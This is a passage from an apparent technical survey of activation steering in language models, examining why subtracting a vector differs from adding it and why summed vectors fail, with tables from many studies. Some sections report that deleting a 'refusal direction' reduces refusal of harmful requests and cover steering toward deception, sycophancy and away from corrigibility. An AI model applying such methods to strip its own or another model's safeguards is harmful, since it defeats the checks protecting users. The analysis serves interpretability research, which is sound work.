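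In the first example of a steering vector, the brevity vector was v = (0, 1, 2). The average activation was (2, 2, 2) for prompts with "Be concise" and (2, 1, 0) for prompts without it, so a₀ is 0.2.

| Operation | Prompt with "Be concise" | Amount of v | Prompt without | Amount of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2, 2) | 1.2 | (2, 1, 0) | 0.2 |
| Subtract v | (2, 1, 0) | 0.2 | (2, 0, −2) | −0.8 |
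| Delete the component | (2, 0.8, −0.4) | 0 | (2, 0.8, −0.4) | 0 |
| Move to the reference | (2, 1, 0) | 0.2 | (2, 1, 0) | 0.2 |

Subtracting the vector turns the average activation with the behavior into the average activation without it. But if an activation already has an ordinary amount of the component along that vector, subtraction pushes it far below that amount. Setting the component to its reference value instead leaves such an activation unchanged.

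Only subtraction reverses adding v. The other two operations can make activations with different amounts of v identical, and adding a single vector can't then restore them all. An experiment that adds a vector in one condition and deletes its component in another doesn't test the equation above.

### Refusal and the reference point

Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that adding a difference-in-means vector to chat models' activations makes them refuse harmless requests, and that removing the activations' component along that vector reduces refusal of harmful ones. One direction can therefore be used to increase or reduce refusal, but the two effects come from different operations on different prompts.

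Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, object that deletion treats zero as the natural level of a behavior. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, so "no refusal" can correspond to any amount of the vector. Suppose we add 100 to the third coordinate of every activation in the brevity example. The brevity vector would still be (0, 1, 2), because the 100 cancels in the subtraction, but the amounts of v would rise from 1.2 and 0.2 to 41.2 and 40.2. Deletion would then move an ordinary activation by 40.2 times the vector, which is most of the activation's length.

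This may be what happened in one of their ten models, a recurrent network. Deleting the component made the network produce nonsense, but setting it to its average over non-refusing examples kept the text coherent. In Llama 3 8B, setting the component directly made refusal depend less on the request than adding the vector did. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, so the gap between harmful and harmless requests doesn't change. The request still had some effect after Marshall and colleagues fixed the component, so either their vector was imperfect or refusal also depends on something outside this direction.

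A nonzero reference point explains why deleting a behavior differs from subtracting it, but not why subtracting it would differ from the reverse of adding it. If the behavior's score at activation h is F(h) = c + b · h, adding the vector v changes the score by b · v and subtracting v changes it by −b · v, because the constant c cancels in both cases.

When the response is nonlinear, the effect of adding a vector depends on the starting activation. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) reports that a vector fitted to move examples toward a behavior they lack can harm examples that already show it.

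### What a ceiling does

A bounded scale, such as probability, can make a linear system look asymmetric. If adding v always raises a behavior's log-odds by 2 and subtracting it always lowers them by 2, the behavior's probability can still rise and fall by different amounts.

| Starting log-odds | Starting probability | After adding v | After subtracting v | Rise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
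| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| +2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

In the last row, the fall is 79 percent of the difference between the lowest and highest probabilities. A researcher who looked only at that row might conclude that the vector suppresses the behavior better than it produces it.

Converting to log-odds doesn't remove every asymmetry. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), which studies prompts instead of vectors, gives a hypothetical example of a model that favors the young over the old 60 percent of the time. One prompt raises this to 80 percent, but the opposite prompt lowers it only to 55 percent. The changes in log-odds are 0.98 and 0.20, so the 100 percent ceiling on probabilities can't explain the difference.

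### Raising and lowering personality traits

Zai and colleagues, who built the joint personality vectors described earlier, also steered eight traits individually up and down in three models and used a questionnaire to score each trait from 0 to 100. Decreases from the unsteered score made up 81 percent of the total range in Llama, 75 percent in Gemma and 63 percent in Qwen. The largest decrease was 45.4 points, while no trait increased by more than 10.8. They attribute the small increases to the high unsteered scores, which were already between 64 and 90.

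But most of these comparisons don't use equal strengths. For checking logic in Llama, the lowest score came at strength −0.30 and the highest at 0.02. The lowest and highest scores came at equal and opposite strengths for just five of the 24 combinations of model and trait. The table shows those five, with log-odds calculated by treating a score of 81.6 as a probability of 0.816.

| Model and trait | Baseline | Fall (points) | Rise (points) | Fall (log-odds) | Rise (log-odds) |
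|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extroverted feeling | 81.6 | 41.9 | 10.8 | 1.91 | 1.01 |
| Qwen, extroverted thinking | 77.1 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen, introverted intuition | 69.2 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Gemma, extroverted thinking | 71.6 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Gemma, introverted intuition | 64.1 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

In the four cases with small effects, subtraction nearly reverses addition. In Llama, the change of scale explains only part of the asymmetry, because the fall from subtraction is still almost twice the rise from addition. The compassion scores from Feng and colleagues look similarly asymmetric, falling by 1.36 in log-odds at strength −1 and rising by 0.86 at strength 1.

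These five cases may also be atypical. In many of the others, the highest score came at a much lower strength than the lowest score did, so adding more of the vector either stopped raising the score or kept the model from completing the questionnaire.

General damage to the model could explain some of the falls. A model scores 50 if it gives the middle answer to every question, and averages 50 if it answers at random. Every unsteered score was above 50, so any disturbance that makes the answers less meaningful lowers every trait's score. Zai and colleagues discarded settings in which the model completed less than 80 percent of the questionnaires, but a completed questionnaire can still contain meaningless answers. General damage is not enough to explain a score below 50, but only five of the 24 traits fell that far.

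Gangloff used random vectors to check for such damage when subtracting vectors for mathematical concepts. At one strength, subtracting the concept vectors lowered a judge's rating of how much the text was about the concept by 0.18, but random vectors also lowered it by 0.11.

A high baseline also seems to limit how far addition can raise a trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered two models toward 53 traits. The nine task-related traits, such as being resourceful, already scored at least 70 out of 100 and rose by an average of 3.8 points in one model and 2.4 in the other. A more varied set of general traits, such as sarcasm and optimism, rose by an average of 21.4 and 11.3 points. Zeng and colleagues didn't subtract any vectors, so their results don't show whether subtraction would have greatly lowered the traits that rose only slightly.

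### Toward English and away from it

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) paired English with other languages and found the direction that best separates each pair. The study then pushed English prompts toward the other language, and prompts in that language toward English. The table gives the percentage of outputs in both cases, across all layers and strengths tested, that were mostly in the target language and not too repetitive.

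| Model and other language | Away from English (%) | Toward English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B, Chinese | 28.8 | 51.8 |
| Llama 1B, Chinese | 14.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen 9B, Chinese | 6.6 | 82.5 |
| Llama 8B, Chinese | 13.7 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 12B, Chinese | 20.9 | 34.5 |
| Granite 8B, Chinese | 11.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2B, Spanish | 23.2 | 44.7 |
| Llama 1B, Spanish | 20.2 | 35.9 |

Steering toward English was easier in all eight settings. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction had a consistent advantage.

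The scoring may exaggerate the difference for Chinese. Srivastav measured the share of characters in Chinese script, so any text without Chinese characters could count as English. This scoring method can't explain the whole pattern, because the Spanish experiments were scored with a language classifier. Also, in one comparison, Chinese answers stayed 87 percent Chinese with a random vector of the same size, while the real vector removed almost all of the Chinese.

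A more likely explanation is that the models favor English from the start. When Srivastav used instructions instead of vectors in the smallest Qwen model, instructions to answer in Chinese worked 83 percent of the time and instructions to answer in English worked 100 percent of the time. Srivastav also tested an operation called ablation, which moves the component to its average over both languages, halfway between them. At the last layer of that model, this reduced the share of Chinese prompts answered in Chinese from 89 to 18 percent, so the halfway point was much closer to English in its effect on the output.

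This asymmetry can occur even if the response is linear. Suppose the log-odds of answering in English are +6 after an English prompt and −2 after a Chinese one, and that adding the vector raises them by 4 while subtracting it lowers them by 4. Adding it after the Chinese prompt and subtracting it after the English prompt both give log-odds of +2, an 88 percent chance of English. Steering toward English succeeds and steering away from it fails, although the vector shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both cases.

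### When reversal works

In some experiments, subtracting a vector has roughly the opposite effect of adding it. Gangloff counted how often a mathematical concept appeared in text steered with its vector. The unsteered rate was 0.51 occurrences per 100 words. At two moderate strengths, adding the vector raised the rate to 0.69 and 0.73, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.43 and 0.33. At the higher of these strengths, the rise of 0.22 nearly matches the fall of 0.18. At much higher strengths, both directions produced broken text, with repeated connecting words after addition and stray punctuation after subtraction.

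Side effects can reverse too. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that weak steering toward some concepts slightly improved a small Gemma model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. When they reversed the vectors, some of these gains disappeared and others became losses. They call this an asymmetry, but a linear effect would turn gains into losses, so only the gains that disappeared without becoming losses depart from linearity.

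Adding and subtracting a vector can also have opposite effects that are both the reverse of those intended. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) built difference-in-means vectors from the outputs of single attention heads. Some of these vectors reliably distinguished text with a concept from text without it, yet adding them suppressed the concept and subtracting them promoted it. The effect changed fairly steadily as the strength went from negative to positive, so it was still reversible. Flipping the signs of such vectors improved an existing steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. Researchers who only subtract a vector could mistake this inversion for a failure to suppress the concept.

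### What "not X" points to

Subtraction may also fail because the absence of a behavior isn't itself a behavior. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Guang and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from sparse autoencoder features. They added features that were stronger in examples of the target behavior and tried subtracting those that were stronger in the other examples. Subtracting features often made steering worse, so they left this step out of their final method.

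The features for praise suggest why. The features to add had related meanings, such as admiration, encouragement and good wishes, while the features to subtract included criticism, crime, sarcasm, fatigue and possessive pronouns. A text can differ from praise in many ways, and suppressing all of them may remove patterns the model needs for coherent writing. But the detailed comparison covered only two behaviors, with ten samples per setting. It also subtracted the alternatives while adding praise, so it didn't test subtracting the praise vector itself.

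In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) built a vector for good news by comparing good news with neutral versions of the same message, then tested both adding and subtracting it. Each score was the average log-probability of words such as "congratulations" minus that of words such as "sorry" and "noted." The table shows how many of 50 neutral prompts had scores that moved in the intended direction.

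| Model | More positive after adding (%) | More negative after subtracting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 100 | 70 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 100 | 82 |
| Qwen 3B | 92 | 84 |

A difference of log-probabilities has no upper or lower limit, so a limit on the score doesn't explain why subtraction worked less often. The choice of comparison might explain it, because subtracting this vector from a neutral prompt moves it away from good news, but the way the vector was built doesn't guarantee that bad news lies in that direction. Venkatesh found that good news had its strongest effect on the output a little past the middle of the network, and bad news in the first third, and argues that they are separate processes instead of two ends of one scale. Still, the average score rose steadily from strength −20 to strength 20 in all three models, so subtraction lowered the score on average, but less reliably than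 addition raised it.

This explanation fits the other asymmetries less well. Zai and colleagues compared characters with high and low scores on each trait, and Srivastav compared two particular languages. Both ends of each vector came from real examples, yet both studies found an asymmetry.

### Features that are never negative

Some features may be present or absent but have no meaningful opposite. In a sparse autoencoder, every feature has a strength of zero or more. If the model's later layers treat features the same way, subtracting a feature that isn't active does nothing. Suppose the response to a feature is max(0, x), and adding v raises x by 2. In text where x is 0, adding v raises the response to 2, but subtracting it leaves the response at 0. In text where x is 5, adding v raises the response to 7 and subtracting it lowers the response to 3, so the changes are equal and opposite.

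If features are one-sided, adding a behavior should have a larger effect than subtracting it when the behavior is absent, and the two effects should be equally large when the behavior is already strong. That doesn't fit the results in Llama, where the traits started high and subtracting lowered them much more than adding raised them.

A typical steering vector raises some features and lowers others. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, examined a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in a small Gemma model. Of the features active in examples with or without the behavior, 51.2 percent were stronger in the examples without it. Adding the vector therefore lowers about as many features as it raises, and subtracting it reverses which features are raised and which are lowered. Whether adding or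 subtracting works better should depend on which features are active in the prompt.

Lowering one feature can also resemble raising another. In the same model, one feature was strong in the examples without corrigibility, so the steering vector pointed against that feature's direction. This direction had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with the direction of a second feature, which was rarely active in examples with or without corrigibility. Moving the activation one unit against the first direction therefore moves it 0.82 units along the second, and the autoencoder wrongly included the second feature in its decomposition of the vector. Mayne and colleagues didn't test whether the language model's later layers also respond to this unrelated feature. If they do, a reversed vector would have side effects that the original lacks.

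*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) scaled individual units of a Llama 2 model up or down. On three commonsense reasoning tests, strengthening useful units raised accuracy by 5.1, 12.0 and 2.4 points, and weakening unhelpful ones raised it by 2.8, 0.8 and 2.2. The two methods changed different units, so these results don't compare adding v with subtracting it.

### Matching the baselines

A researcher could rule out a ceiling or floor effect by choosing prompts for which the unsteered model shows the behavior about half the time. If the response is linear in log-odds, adding and subtracting the vector at the same layer and strength should then change the probability by equal amounts. A clear difference would need another explanation, such as general damage to the model's performance.

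The researcher should measure the baseline again with new samples after choosing the prompts. Some prompts will have scored near 50 percent by chance, and their true rates may be much higher or lower.

A second comparison would use prompts with baselines of 12 and 88 percent. In log-odds these are −2 and +2, so adding the vector to the first group should mirror subtracting it from the second. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) already measures the difference between two answers' scores at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, a suitable scale and range for this comparison.

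The persona experiments by Bigelow and colleagues come closest to this test, because the example answers in their prompts moved the baseline across most of the probability scale. At moderate strengths, a straight line in log-odds fitted both addition and subtraction well, which suggests that subtraction roughly reversed addition. But the line has the same slope for both, which could hide a modest asymmetry that fitting separate slopes would reveal.

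## Why does a sum sometimes produce neither behavior?

One of the first attempts to steer several behaviors with a single summed vector mostly failed. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, made difference-in-means vectors for five behaviors in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The behaviors were agreeableness, opposition to immigration, political sycophancy, wealth-seeking and myopia (preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later). Each test question had two possible answers, and the score was how often the model chose the one that fit the behavior.

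One experiment combined five vectors at layer 15 in eight ways. Each combination was either a sum or a mean, weighted the vectors either equally or by the strength that worked best for each one alone, and was either added or subtracted. Only myopia kept a substantial effect in the intended direction, and subtracting the weighted sum raised even myopia above its unsteered level. No combination had a substantial effect on wealth-seeking. Opposition to immigration generally fell when the combined vector was added and rose when it was subtracted. Some combinations made the model give the same answer to nearly every question.

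Adding each vector at its own layer, from 11 to 15, worked better than adding them all at a single layer. Myopia and wealth-seeking then changed about as much as they did with single vectors, while the other effects were weaker or absent. The comparison is biased toward separate layers, though, because van der Weij and colleagues tried 81 overall strengths there and only the eight combinations at a single layer.

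### Up to four writing traits at once

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, ran a larger test with 36 writing traits, such as rhyme, emojis and a formal tone, in a Qwen2.5 model and a Llama 3.1 model. For each trait's vector, they chose the layer (16 or 20) and strength that gave the most of the trait while keeping average coherence at 75 or more out of 100. They then combined pairs of vectors in four ways:

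- Separate layers: add each vector at its own layer and full strength.
- Orthogonalized: remove the second vector's component along the first, then add both at full strength.
- Tuned mean: average the two vectors at their full strengths.
- Unit mean: scale every vector to length 1, average them, and multiply by a fixed strength.

A judge model scored the traits and coherence from 0 to 100.

| Method | Qwen: traits | Qwen: coherence | Llama: traits | Llama: coherence |
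|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector alone | about 76 | – | about 72 | – |
| Separate layers | 50 | 41 | 53 | 48 |
| Orthogonalized | 47 | 37 | 57 | 56 |
| Tuned mean | 45 | 48 | 52 | 65 |
| Unit mean, layer 16 | 37 | 97 | 46 | 95 |
| Unit mean, layer 20 | 56 | 76 | 49 | 88 |

Every method lost at least 15 points of trait expression. The first three methods are hard to compare because the orthogonalized and tuned-mean methods use separate layers whenever the two traits have different best layers.

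To test larger combinations, Subbiah and colleagues had the models write summaries and emails, and a judge rated from −2 to 2 how well each text matched the requested traits. With four traits, most methods scored zero or below. An ordinary summary with no rhymes would presumably also score below zero for rhyme, so a negative score doesn't show that steering reversed a trait. Adding vectors also isn't the only reason for the low scores, because many single vectors worked less well on these tasks, especially summaries, than on the short questions used to build them.

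### One vector cancels the other

The simplest reason a behavior disappears is that the other vector counteracts it. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model warm but not sycophantic, as a therapist should be, by subtracting a sycophancy vector and adding a warmth vector. The scores are percentages, and the last row uses the interaction formula from the two-by-two design.

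| Vectors applied | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Sycophancy subtracted | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Warmth added | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Interaction | +6.0 | −1.0 |

Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowers warmth by 35 points, and adding the warmth vector raises it by only 4.5. If these effects added exactly, the warmth score would be 31. The sum fails to produce warmth because the effects do combine almost linearly, and the large loss outweighs the small gain. The model ended up much less warm than it was without steering.

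We can therefore recognize cancellation when one vector alone lowers the other behavior enough to explain the loss. Removing the overlap between the two vectors raised warmth to 42 or 43 and left sycophancy at 51.5. This recovered only part of the loss, and Ogasawara and colleagues suggest that the traits themselves are partly linked.

Differences in length make cancellation worse. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) found a cosine similarity of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone in a small Llama model. In another set of traits, the longest vector at one layer was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If a single pair had both properties, adding the two vectors at equal strength would move the activation backwards along the shorter one, by 0.26 of its length (1 − 2.8 × 0.45 = −0.26). Something similar might explain the reversed effect on opposition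 to immigration, but van der Weij and colleagues didn't report the angles between their vectors.

### Too much in total or too little of each

Two vectors that don't cancel can still move the activation too far, which shows up as broken text. This happened when Radevski and colleagues summed vectors. Subbiah and colleagues chose strengths that made each trait as strong as possible without breaking the text, so it isn't surprising that adding two vectors at those strengths broke it.

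The damage from adding two vectors can also exceed the sum of their separate damages. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested two Llama models on general knowledge and reasoning questions. Average accuracy was 70.7 percent without steering, 62.3 with one vector and 41.6 with two, so the loss from two vectors was about three and a half times the loss from one.

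Shrinking the sum can remove both behaviors because it leaves less of each vector. Two orthogonal vectors of length 1 have a sum of length √2, so rescaling the sum to length 1 leaves 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 of each. With four such vectors, 0.5 of each remains. If every behavior needs a strength of at least 0.8 to appear, each vector works alone at strength 1, but the rescaled sum produces none of the behaviors, and the text stays fluent and looks unsteered.

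The unit mean cuts the strengths even more because it divides by the number of vectors, so each vector keeps half of the fixed strength with two traits and a quarter with four. If the vectors are orthogonal, the total push shrinks to 0.71 of the fixed strength with two and 0.5 with four. This explains why coherence rose as Subbiah and colleagues added more traits. They suggest that the fixed strength probably has to increase with the number of traits. The means that van der Weij and colleagues tested had the same problem, since each of the five vectors kept only a fifth of its strength.

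Raising the strength again may not help. Suppose a behavior needs a strength of 0.8 and the text becomes unreadable when the activation moves by more than 1. A single vector works at any strength from 0.8 to 1. Two orthogonal vectors, each at 0.8, move the activation by 0.8 × √2 ≈ 1.13, so no strength produces both behaviors in readable text. Activation plateaus would make this failure more likely.

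Ghasemi and colleagues found a pattern like this in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They summed pairs of vectors for deception, evil, humor, empathy, and sycophancy, and varied the strength. Trait scores run from 0 to 10 and coherence scores from 0 to 100.

| Relative strength of the sum | Average trait score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.13 | 92.9 |
| 0.25 | 2.15 | 92.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.16 | 90.1 |
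| 1 | 2.02 | 45.8 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 6.0 |

The text became incoherent before the traits appeared. Single vectors did much better in the same model, raising the average score from 1.29 to 2.89 with a coherence of 83.7. These are averages over all ten pairs, so a few pairs could still have worked at some strength. Cancellation may also have contributed to the failure for pairs such as evil and empathy.

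Ghasemi and colleagues added humor and sycophancy vectors to a Llama model at different layers. The trait score peaked at layer 16, where the output was mostly gibberish.

Gurgurov and colleagues provide the best evidence that a sum can fail because its vectors have the wrong strengths, even when their directions are right. They paired nine languages with 14 behavioral directions, such as formal, funny or toxic, in nine models. Adding each pair at constant strengths gave an average score of 49.6, compared with 72.4 for instructions. They then kept the same directions but trained small functions, called gates, to set each vector's strength at every layer and token. Gates trained separately for each vector raised the score to 64.8, and gates trained together raised it to 82.5.

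So the directions were good enough, and the right strength for one vector depended on the other. This doesn't show that better constant strengths would have worked, because the gates could change the strengths from token to token. The scores are also harmonic means and have the same limits as Kang and colleagues' scores.

### Behaviors that don't fit in one text

Some requests conflict, such as a one-sentence answer and a full screenplay. A sign of conflict is that the model also fails when a prompt asks for both. Gurgurov and colleagues included this comparison with prompting, and the high average score for instructions suggests that most of their combinations were possible. Subbiah and colleagues didn't report it. They took their traits from a benchmark designed to group compatible preferences, but one of its groups asks for rhyme, modern slang and screenplay form, which may be hard for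 a model of the size they used.

Each question that van der Weij and colleagues used tested one behavior, and the model only had to choose an answer, so it never needed to show two behaviors at once. Conflict between behaviors within a text therefore can't explain the failures they found.

### Vectors that were unreliable alone

We shouldn't expect a sum of vectors to produce a behavior that the behavior's own vector rarely produces alone. In the study by van der Weij and colleagues, the sycophancy vector was the least effective, with almost no effect alone. Based on their search for the best strength, they still gave it a weight of 5 in the weighted combinations they subtracted, while no other vector had a weight above 2. Its large weight may have overwhelmed the effects of the others.

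Averages can make an unreliable vector look reliable. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for 40 behaviors on multiple-choice questions in a Llama 2 model and a Qwen model. For each question, they measured how the gap between the two answers' scores changed with steering strength. For several behaviors, steering shifted the gap in the wrong direction on nearly half of the questions.

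Part of the problem was the format of the answers. Tan and colleagues randomly assigned the answer that fit the behavior to A or B, so the vector should not have favored either letter. Some vectors still worked much better when that answer was A, and others when it was B. Behaviors that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.77), so the difficulty lies largely in the behavior or its examples.

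Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found similar results for 36 behaviors in Llama 2. Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of questions overall, and on between 3 and 50 percent for individual behaviors. They also built vectors for each behavior from seven kinds of prompt. Vectors for the same behavior sometimes pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no kind of prompt was clearly more reliable than the others.

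A sum can produce neither behavior because each vector sometimes fails even when used alone. Suppose each of two vectors produces its behavior on 60 percent of prompts and works as well in the sum as it does alone. If their successes are independent, both behaviors appear on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of prompts, and neither appears on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent. With four such vectors, all four behaviors appear together on only 13 percent of prompts.

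Two vectors that each produce their behavior on 60 percent of prompts may not succeed independently. If they work on the same prompts, both behaviors appear on 60 percent of prompts. If their successes overlap as little as possible, both appear on only 20 percent. Each behavior's average is the same in either case, so a researcher has to record which prompts each vector works on to know how often both behaviors appear.

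Two measurements can identify an unreliable vector before anyone adds it to another. Braun and colleagues found that vectors were more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behavior were well separated along the vector. More examples may not fix a vector that fails these tests, because a vector can be precisely estimated and still be unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that, for most behaviors, about 150 pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500 pairs (a cosine similarity above 0.95).

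### Two vectors with one effect

A vector can also reliably change the output without controlling the behavior it is named after. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tested this with Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They made a vector for each framework by subtracting activations under a neutral instruction from activations under an instruction to apply that framework. They steered three models with each vector, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for both frameworks.

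This is a competing-target test, which compares a vector with one built the same way for a rival behavior. A random vector is a weaker control because it lacks whatever the two instructions have in common. The test also needs evidence that the model can distinguish the two behaviors. The instructions provided that evidence. Asking for one framework raised its score and lowered the other's, shifting the gap between them by 0.75 to 1.

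The vectors did not separate the frameworks. At the highest strength in the main experiment, answers steered with the Kantian vector differed from those steered with the utilitarian vector by at most a few hundredths on either score. Between a twentieth and a third of the matched pairs of answers were identical word for word.

The algebra shows what would happen if someone added them. Let s be the average of the two vectors and d half of their difference. Then

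Kantian vector = s + d, and utilitarian vector = s − d,

so their sum is 2s. Everything that distinguishes the frameworks cancels, and what remains is twice the shared part. In these models, d made up only 5 to 8 percent of each vector's squared length. The shared part resembled the effect of asking the model to apply some unnamed ethical framework, so the sum would mostly double that request. Xu and Sun didn't test the sum itself.

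In the earlier brevity and French example, the sum also doubled the shared part but kept both specific parts. The problem arises when the specific parts are small or opposed. Vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones had less in common, and each moved the answers toward its own tone.

If each vector raises the rival behavior about as much as its own, this indicates a generic effect. *SteerCheck* (2026) addresses the same problem by examining which controls are needed to attribute a change in output to the direction a vector is named after.

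### Telling the causes apart

The order of the checks matters, because a weak vector or an impossible request makes the later results hard to interpret. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Ask for both behaviors in words. If the model fails, the behaviors may conflict or be too difficult for it.
2. Test each vector alone at its usual strength and record the result for every prompt. If it often fails, it was unreliable before the addition. If it raises a rival behavior equally, its effect is generic.
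3. Test each vector alone at the strength it has in the sum. If it worked in step 2 but fails here, rescaling has left too little of it.
4. Add the vectors and score coherence. If the text is broken, lower both strengths together. If both behaviors appear before the text breaks, the original push was too large. If they never do, no common scaling of those strengths works.
5. If the text is coherent but a behavior is missing, add up the separate effects on its score. If they predict the loss, one vector canceled the other. If they don't, the vectors interact, perhaps through normalization or another non-linear step.

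Ghasemi and colleagues came closest to completing these checks. In their Qwen model, single vectors raised the target trait in every example, but only 29 percent of the target traits improved when they summed two vectors. Unreliable vectors therefore can't explain the failure. The model could also express more of these traits in pairs, since ORBIT, which rotates activations instead of adding vectors to them, raised the average score for pairs from 1.66 to 3.44 and kept the text coherent. Together with the test of different strengths, this suggests that the sum makes the text incoherent before it produces the traits. Ghasemi and colleagues didn't report the separate effects for each pair, so it's unknown how much cancellation contributed.

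Ogasawara and colleagues measured four conditions for warmth and sycophancy, which are enough to identify cancellation. Gurgurov and colleagues compared sums with instructions and single vectors, then showed that changing only the vectors' strengths could recover most of the loss.

The causes of the other failures are less clear. Radevski and colleagues showed that instructions worked, but didn't report how well each vector worked alone. Subbiah and colleagues tested each vector alone but didn't test the same combinations with instructions, and they kept the strength of the mean of the unit vectors fixed as they added traits. Their results are consistent with too large a push when the vectors kept their full strengths, and too little of each trait when they averaged unit vectors. Van der Weij and colleagues offered explanations for their results but didn't test them. Their data point to an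 ineffective sycophancy vector and, for the means, to strengths cut to a fifth, but neither clearly explains why adding the vectors reduced opposition to immigration.
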